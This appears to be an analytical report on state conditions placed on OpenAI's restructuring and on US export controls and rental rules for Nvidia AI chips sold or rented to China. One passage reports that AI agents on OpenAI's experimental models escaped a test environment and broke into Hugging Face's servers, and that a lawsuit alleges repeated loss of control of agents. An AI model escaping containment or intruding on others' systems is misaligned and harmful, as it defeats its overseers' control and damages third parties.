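The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's terms, and Delaware's conditions largely match them. The table lists California's main terms, in which "the PBC" means OpenAI's new for-profit company.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them | Applies while the nonprofit holds its special Class N shares, which its own board may decide to give up |
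| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Applies only to "safety and security issues" |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective approval right over the PBC's safety actions, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds | The committee may step in but does not have to |
| Notice | The nonprofit tells the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California | The state gets notice, not a right of consent |
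| Enforcement | San Francisco's Superior Court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | The two sides can end it together |

The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors is weaker than it looks, because most of the same people sit on both boards and the nonprofit's directors are mostly appointing themselves. The states only partly addressed this overlap. The chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit.

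The 21 days give the attorney general time to go to court before a change takes effect. The period starts only when the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transaction. California's agreement not to object also depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so the state could argue for reopening the matter if OpenAI misled it. But the memorandum sets no penalties for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy.

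Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by a vote of its own board, but OpenAI cannot drop these terms that way. The terms could still be renegotiated, which is the problem Dewatripont found in contracts meant to reassure outsiders. A future attorney general with other priorities could agree with OpenAI to cancel the memorandum without the consent of the critics who had pressed for it.

### A negotiated approval or a working veto

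OpenAI's ability to leave California and its need for capital arguably turned the attorneys general's veto into a negotiated approval. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and cleared a path to a stock market listing. Six of the nine introductory clauses in California's memorandum describe OpenAI's benefits to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. The first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay alongside the concessions Bonta won on safety and charitable assets. Delaware had its own interest in the deal. Senator Chris Coons praised the agreement for reinforcing the state's position "at the forefront of corporate governance" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator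 Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)).

But moving out of California would have been a poor way to avoid either state's veto. Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, regardless of where its staff worked. California would have kept its authority for as long as the nonprofit did business or held assets in the state. A threat to leave could have made it politically harder for Bonta to refuse, but it could not have removed either veto. And if Bonta mainly wanted to keep OpenAI in California, he did not get much. OpenAI's promise to stay is subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to the directors' legal duties, and the company can leave after giving 21 days' notice.

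OpenAI's need for capital probably helped the states more than it helped the company. As much as $20 billion depended on a year-end deadline, so even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have been very expensive. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to make concessions to avoid a delay.

The better evidence that the veto worked is that OpenAI planned in December 2024 to remove the nonprofit from control of the business, but under the October 2025 plan the nonprofit kept control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI was under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and the petitioners at the same time, so the states may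 not deserve all the credit.

Most of what the states won was already in place. Under the memorandum, the safety committee's approval right is to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap and took a fixed share of the company, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at about 26%, worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it describes the rule on safety decisions as crucial to save.

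The states' veto power changed the plan, and some of their conditions for consent benefited the states more than humanity. A forecaster who asked only whether the states would approve the conversion would have missed most of this, because the answer would have been "yes" whether the nonprofit kept or lost control.

### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI was allowed to restructure at all. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit's founding mission and profiting from doing so. *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit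 up to $150 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jury concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that when he filed in 2024. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form.

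The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether anyone breached such a trust, or whether Microsoft helped them do so. OpenAI denied that the donations created a trust, arguing that they came without conditions. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reports that the judge hinted an appeal would be difficult.

The ruling that Musk sued too late does not cover the promises that OpenAI made to two states in October 2025. The attorneys general are now the obvious people to enforce those promises, since Musk, the donor with the most money and motivation to sue, has lost.

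### The first year under the conditions

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee has some effect. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. But the committee has had its authority since September 2024, so some of these delays may predate the states' agreements. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is close to what Weissman had alleged.

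In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The states' conditions cover safety and security decisions like these, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about them at the time.

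The coalition's September review covered 20 commitments. The coalition rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, in most cases because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially broken, including the rule on safety decisions and the duty to give the nonprofit adequate resources. It found no evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the PBC.

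OpenAI did meet the one-year deadline for appointing a second director who serves only the nonprofit. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about seven weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

Both states have since investigated the Hugging Face attack. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Delaware had done the same by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

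On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack.

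The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California could have used those laws against an AI company that had signed no memorandum, so the suit is weak evidence that the 2025 conditions can be enforced. The suit also suggests that the regular meetings promised in the memorandum did not give the state the information it wanted. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee had the power to intervene.

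## Selling AI chips directly to China

OpenAI needed the attorneys general's consent for a single restructuring, but Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, needs US government licences to sell its better chips to China, and the government can change its licensing policy at any time. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government banned sales of the best chips to China, allowed weaker ones, and then stopped those too. It later allowed a stronger chip in return for a share of the revenue, but by then the Chinese government had begun to refuse Nvidia's chips.

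### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that companies need a licence to export to certain countries. The exporter's application names the buyer and the intended use, and BIS and other agencies decide under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer but can still refuse.

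An AI chip needs a licence mainly because of its performance. BIS's chief measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is almost ten times the control threshold, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank. (Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell is the newer one.)

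Chip designers can also use a published threshold to work out how much performance to remove. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and based the controls on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its processing performance relative to its area. ICTbusiness' *Nvidia to Write-Off $5.5 Billion as US Expands Measures on China* describes how Nvidia reconfigured the H100 again as the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

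These redesigns were legal bypasses, and the H20 was a big one. Nvidia made about 1 million H20s in 2024, according to an estimate quoted by the Institute for Progress. The H20 was also more useful than its TPP suggests, because it kept its fast memory. A chip running a trained model (inference) spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing power.

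### Two forecasts that rely on the controls

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligent AI. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's estimates of computing power. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, with chip efficiency growing by a factor of 1.35 each year and chip production by a factor of 1.65. China's share would stay at about 12%, or roughly 12 million H100 equivalents by then.

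Dean expected poor enforcement of the controls, a lot of smuggling, and Chinese-made chips about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China a slightly larger share of the world's compute, 15% in 2024 against 75% for the United States, and also forecasts that the split will last through 2027. In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share into one national project, while the leading American company has 15–20% of the world's compute. China therefore trails by only three to six months.

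The group thought Washington might tighten the controls once it took the race more seriously. The group had allowed for bad enforcement, but licensing better chips is a different risk, because open sales can be much larger than smuggling.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much more of the AI computing power made in 2026 the United States would get than China under different export policies. It considered the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, and that US customers would get 75% of the American chips not meant for China. If China got no American chips, the United States would get the equivalent of about 5.17 million B300s, 31 times as many as China.

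| Policy | China's new compute, in B300 equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles in 4% of planned US production | About 443,000 | 11.7 times |
| B30A exports equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned production | About 1.3 million | 4.0 times |

The quantities for China in the last two rows follow from the institute's inputs. All three rows assume that chipmakers can expand production, so selling chips to China doesn't reduce the supply for American customers. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other US companies also sell similar chips, China would lead by a factor of 1.1.

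China makes so few chips that even modest imports greatly reduce the US advantage. Smuggling 4% of American production cuts that advantage by more than half.

The institute's December report repeated the analysis for the H200. Without exports or smuggling, it put the US advantage at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether American companies make full use of 4-bit calculations, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips don't. With unlimited H200 exports, the advantage fell to between 1.3 and 4.0 times without 4-bit calculations, and between 2.1 and 6.7 times with them.

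### The H20 and the 15% payment

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia said it expected up to $5.5 billion in charges, and that the restriction also applied to the MI308, a chip from its rival AMD.

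The government reversed itself that summer. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chips it licensed for sale in China. "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy," an Nvidia executive said that month (Fortune, 2025).

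This arrangement was close to paying a regulator for consent, except that the money was to go to the government rather than an official. The payment did nothing to reduce the risk Washington had cited in April, that H20s would be used in Chinese supercomputers. The arrangement makes more sense if officials had decided that the risk was small, in which case the 15% was extra revenue.

Washington had little chance to collect it. In September the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) by ITIF, a US technology policy think tank. The Institute for Progress describes a narrower ban on two of Nvidia's weaker chips, including the H20.

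### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Nvidia wanted permission to sell China a better chip, but President Trump refused to let China have the B30A in trade negotiations that autumn. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200. AMD could sell its MI325X, and the government would take a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier.

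BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applications that meet the following conditions get case-by-case review, while others still face a presumption of denial.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Processing power | A TPP below 21,000 |
| Memory | Total bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (the H200 has 4,800) |
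| Volume | Exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured by processing power, may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received of the same chip since its launch |
| US supply | Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory must check every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample |
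| Buyers | No military or weapons use; the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries |

The B30A would have a TPP of about 30,000, so the rule allows the H200 but still blocks the B30A, which Trump had refused to approve.

The volume cap is harder to convert into a number of chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* quotes an estimate that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without limits, China would probably have bought more than 2 million in a year. Carnegie thought it mattered most whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. The cap falls between those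 amounts, and it would grow slowly as American customers moved on to Blackwell chips.

The rule covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship the same chips from another country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip to the United States before sending it to China. There, the laboratory can test the chip and the government can charge a 25% import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips have to pass through the United States first.

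Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the agency's announcement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The US government's financial return was modest. Nvidia later reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in one quarter, so a 25% charge on the full price would have raised about $600 million. The United States may also have gained something in the trade negotiations, but nobody outside them can estimate its value.

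BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as export control law allows, and it could withdraw the rule in the same way. It can also refuse any individual licence application. Nvidia therefore won a better chance of getting licences for as long as the policy lasted.

### Beijing refuses, and Nvidia stops

US approval was of little use without Chinese approval. On the day BIS released the rule, Bloomberg reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

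Beijing later softened its position. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the power to run them.

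In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips there had already reached China.

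The size of the stockpile is uncertain, because the estimate of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of quarterly sales had covered all 600,000, each chip would have sold for $4,000, but even the weaker H20 sold for about $11,500. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters, it had not yet booked the sales, or the estimate is too high.

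Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card had the H20's processing power, 3 million of them would match about 450,000 H200s, more than twice Beijing's reported limit on H200s. The cards might not all be delivered, though, and Beijing had banned a similar card in 2025.

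On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

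Beijing's limits are the obvious explanation, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stock of chips that customers couldn't import. US politics may also have contributed. Huang, who had done the most to win the approval, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the government had issued new export rules one day before Kress spoke, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

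A sale therefore needed the consent of Washington, Beijing and Nvidia. Nvidia could offer Washington a share of its revenue, but it had much less to offer Beijing, which worried about depending on American technology and wanted its own chipmakers to get the sales.

### Would sales make China dependent or speed it up?

Supporters of sales think that export controls help China build its own AI chip industry. Chinese developers would generally rather buy Nvidia's chips, which are better and run more reliable software. If they can't, they have to buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei then gets revenue to improve its chips, along with expert users who find and fix the faults in its software. Over time it could become a serious rival to Nvidia in other countries too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was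 "a disservice to our country".

China's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. ITIF argues that China banned Nvidia's chips because it would rather support domestic companies, even if their products lag, and that the earlier American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". It adds that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, so the United States would keep its lead.

Opponents reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can make chips for. The Institute for Progress expected China's output in 2026 to be 1–2% of America's, a gap that depends on separate controls on chipmaking equipment. An H200 sold to China would then add to Chinese computing power without displacing a Huawei chip. Beijing could still reserve part of the market for Huawei, and would keep pursuing self-sufficiency whatever Washington did.

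The H200 was not obsolete either. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. The institute estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money, which the Chinese government could partly cover. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and calls chip controls the only US policy that can slow China's progress in AI.

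AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling China a limited number of chips that match what it can already make in commercial quantities. American firms could then compete with Huawei without selling Chinese developers better chips than they could buy at home. The H200 would not qualify because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip of 2025.

China had its own debate about whether to buy the chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp there that wanted the best available chips because China would otherwise fall behind. The terms reported in July look like a compromise between this camp and its opponents. Beijing let in Nvidia's chips for training, where they would do most to help Chinese companies catch up, but tried to keep the inference market for domestic suppliers. This weakens the American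 case for sales, because Washington can't count on them to make China dependent on American chips as long as Beijing can choose which chips to admit.

On the evidence so far, the opponents have the better argument about 2026, because China was so short of chips. The supporters' argument is about a longer period. If Huawei can supply most of China's demand in the 2030s, that may be partly because its customers had no alternative for years.

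### How the two forecasts fared

The Institute for Progress estimated what would happen if the United States sold the H200. It did not predict the sale, so the approval alone doesn't count against it. Its estimates can also be used to gauge roughly how much difference the limits on sales made. A 21-fold American advantage implies that China would produce the equivalent of about 246,000 B300s in 2026, counting only 8-bit calculations. By that measure, an H200 is equivalent to about 0.4 of a B300.

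If China admitted 200,000 H200s, the most that Beijing was reported to be considering, the US advantage would fall from 21 times to about 16 times. It would be about 11 times with 600,000 and 8 times with the 1 million that the American cap seems to allow. These figures leave out smuggling and the graphics cards, so the real advantage is probably smaller. Even so, all three estimates are well above the 1.3 to 4.0 times that the institute expected from unlimited sales.

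The institute's weaker assumption was about China's own restrictions on Nvidia. In October 2025 it thought these would probably be short-lived or shrink, because Chinese companies badly needed chips. In December it wrote that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200, and it expected companies to buy large quantities. Beijing did relent a little, but a year later it was still rationing a chip that Chinese companies would pay three times the old price for.

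*AI 2027*'s forecast of China's share held up better, at least through the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies then owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than half of Dean's 12%. But Epoch's figure excludes smuggled chips, which Dean counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share to roughly 8–10%.

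ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. Epoch's figures imply a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, so China's share would be 13 or 14%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data to put China's share at 11.5%, measured by electricity use. So 12% was a good estimate if smuggled chips and rented computing power count toward China's share.

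The forecast of China's share of the world's AI computing power held even though Washington acted quite differently from the scenario. Dean projected a world stock of 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 200,000 of them would add half a percentage point to China's share, and the full 1 million would add 2.5 points. The American cap and Beijing's refusal kept the change too small to invalidate the forecast. Dean's projection runs to December 2027, so Beijing has a year to admit the chips in Hong Kong, but all 600,000 would add only 1.5 points.

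## Renting AI chips to Chinese firms abroad

US export licences and Chinese import limits both applied to chips entering China. A Chinese company could get around both by using chips in another country. An engineer in Shanghai can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the finished model.

Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop Chinese firms from renting AI chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The regulations cover exports of goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer who sends in work and gets back results receives none of these. The opinion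 had little effect at the time, because there were no controls on AI chips to get around. Once those controls began in October 2022, the opinion kept C, the cost of a bypass, at roughly the ordinary price of renting a server.

Renting chips to Chinese firms abroad leaves the United States with more control than selling the chips to China would. A data-centre operator can cut off a tenant overnight, and Washington can threaten the operator's supply of new chips. But a company that rents chips for three months to train a model keeps the model even if it is cut off afterwards.

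### Rental, subsidiaries and smuggling

US law treated lawful chip rental, smuggling, and purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries very differently, but arguments about Chinese access to chips often lump them together.

| Practice | Who holds the chips | Where they run | US rules before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | A data-centre company with no Chinese parent | Outside China | No licence needed to sell computing time |
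| Purchase by a subsidiary | A Chinese company's foreign unit | Outside China | Licence required from November 2023, though exporters came to doubt that it still applied |
| Smuggling | A buyer in China, supplied by intermediaries who hide the destination | Usually in China | Illegal |

One rental project can raise more than one export-control problem. A data-centre company that looks independent may turn out to have a Chinese parent, in which case its chip purchases needed a licence. Chips sold for a rental business in Southeast Asia may also end up in China. The original export papers could look the same in every case, so officials have to find out who owns the buyer and whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

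### How the earlier controls lapsed

In January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and capped how much computing power many countries could import. According to the law firm O'Melveny, those countries included India, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel. A cap on Singapore's imports would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent there.

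The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. According to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised a replacement. American companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

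BIS then left the rule in its regulations for 18 months. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) called this "regulatory purgatory" and warned data-centre investors that this administration or a later one could start enforcing the rule again.

The decision also caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer itself was in Singapore. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the same section of the regulations as its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the older one.

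The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered them a year later, on 31 May 2026, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied and had never been part of the non-enforcement policy. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead reports that the Commerce Department created an opening in May 2025 and left it open for a year, and that it is unclear how many chips went through.

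The difference matters to anyone who sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary that year. BIS's position is that these sellers broke the law, and its guidance referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. BIS was more lenient with data centres that already had the chips, allowing operators acting in good faith to keep using and servicing them "until further notice".

None of this affected rental. Congress had tried to address it with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority from chip exports to remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate still had to pass it. BIS eventually found a way to restrict rental without the extra authority.

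### The November 2026 rule

Press accounts give several dates for the new rule because BIS released it in stages. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), is dated 15 November. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

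The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated the end use of chips rather than declaring that renting one out is an export. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export an advanced AI chip, ship it on to another country or transfer it within a country if the company knows that the chip is destined for a data centre serving certain customers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already authorises BIS to regulate all three transactions, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out. Wiley Rein concludes that the 2009 opinion survives in a much narrower form.

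| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Amount of computing | More than 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that share work over a network |
| Location of the data centre | Anywhere in the world |
| Later changes | An operator needs a licence before it starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for another purpose |
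| Named countries | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced AI chips, whoever will use them; the Commerce Secretary can add more countries |
| Exceptions | Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the data-centre control; companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters meet reporting rules |
| Review | Case by case for the data-centre control |
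| Transition | Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence; some shipments already on their way have 30 days |

The data-centre control and the five-country requirement are easy to confuse. The data-centre control covers data centres everywhere, including in the United States' closest allies, if their customers come from arms-embargoed nations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly summarises the control as covering data centres located in those nations.

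The threshold of 12 million TPP is low. It equals about 760 H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A Chinese developer with 760 H200s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some models trained with more operations than that.

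A developer could still rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres. This setup would be poor for training one model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and data centres linked closely enough to allow that would count as a single data centre. It would work much better for inference, because each user's question can go to a different site. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference.

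BIS makes an exception for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This exception may be harder to police, because a tenant can use the same chips to rank videos one week and train a language model the next. A data centre that relies on it has to know what its tenant is running as well as who the tenant is. The exception could cover a lot of rented computing for ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

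BIS also threatened import restrictions, tougher licence requirements and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. It closed some of the ways for chip designers in restricted countries to get advanced chips made abroad.

### Megaspeed

The best-known rental business was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia. It then sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies trying to catch up in AI.

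*The Information* gives a larger figure for the trade. In a headline that appears with its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, it attributes more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales "to China" to Jensen Huang's ties with Alice Huang, a former senior executive at Megaspeed. "To China" could mean that the chips went there, which would be smuggling unless BIS had licensed it, or that they stayed in Southeast Asia and had Chinese users.

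Suppose that in autumn 2025 a company like Megaspeed bought 10,000 H200s for a site in Malaysia and rented them all to one Chinese customer. Shipping the chips to Malaysia did not in itself require a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But the seller needed one if the buyer's ultimate parent was in China, at least as BIS now reads the 2023 requirement. Under the 2009 opinion, the regulations did not cover the rental. So the project was lawful if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the chips stayed in Malaysia.

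BIS may not share Wiley Rein's reading of the old rules on rental. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. If BIS acts on those assertions, companies that thought they had found a lawful workaround may have to defend it in court.

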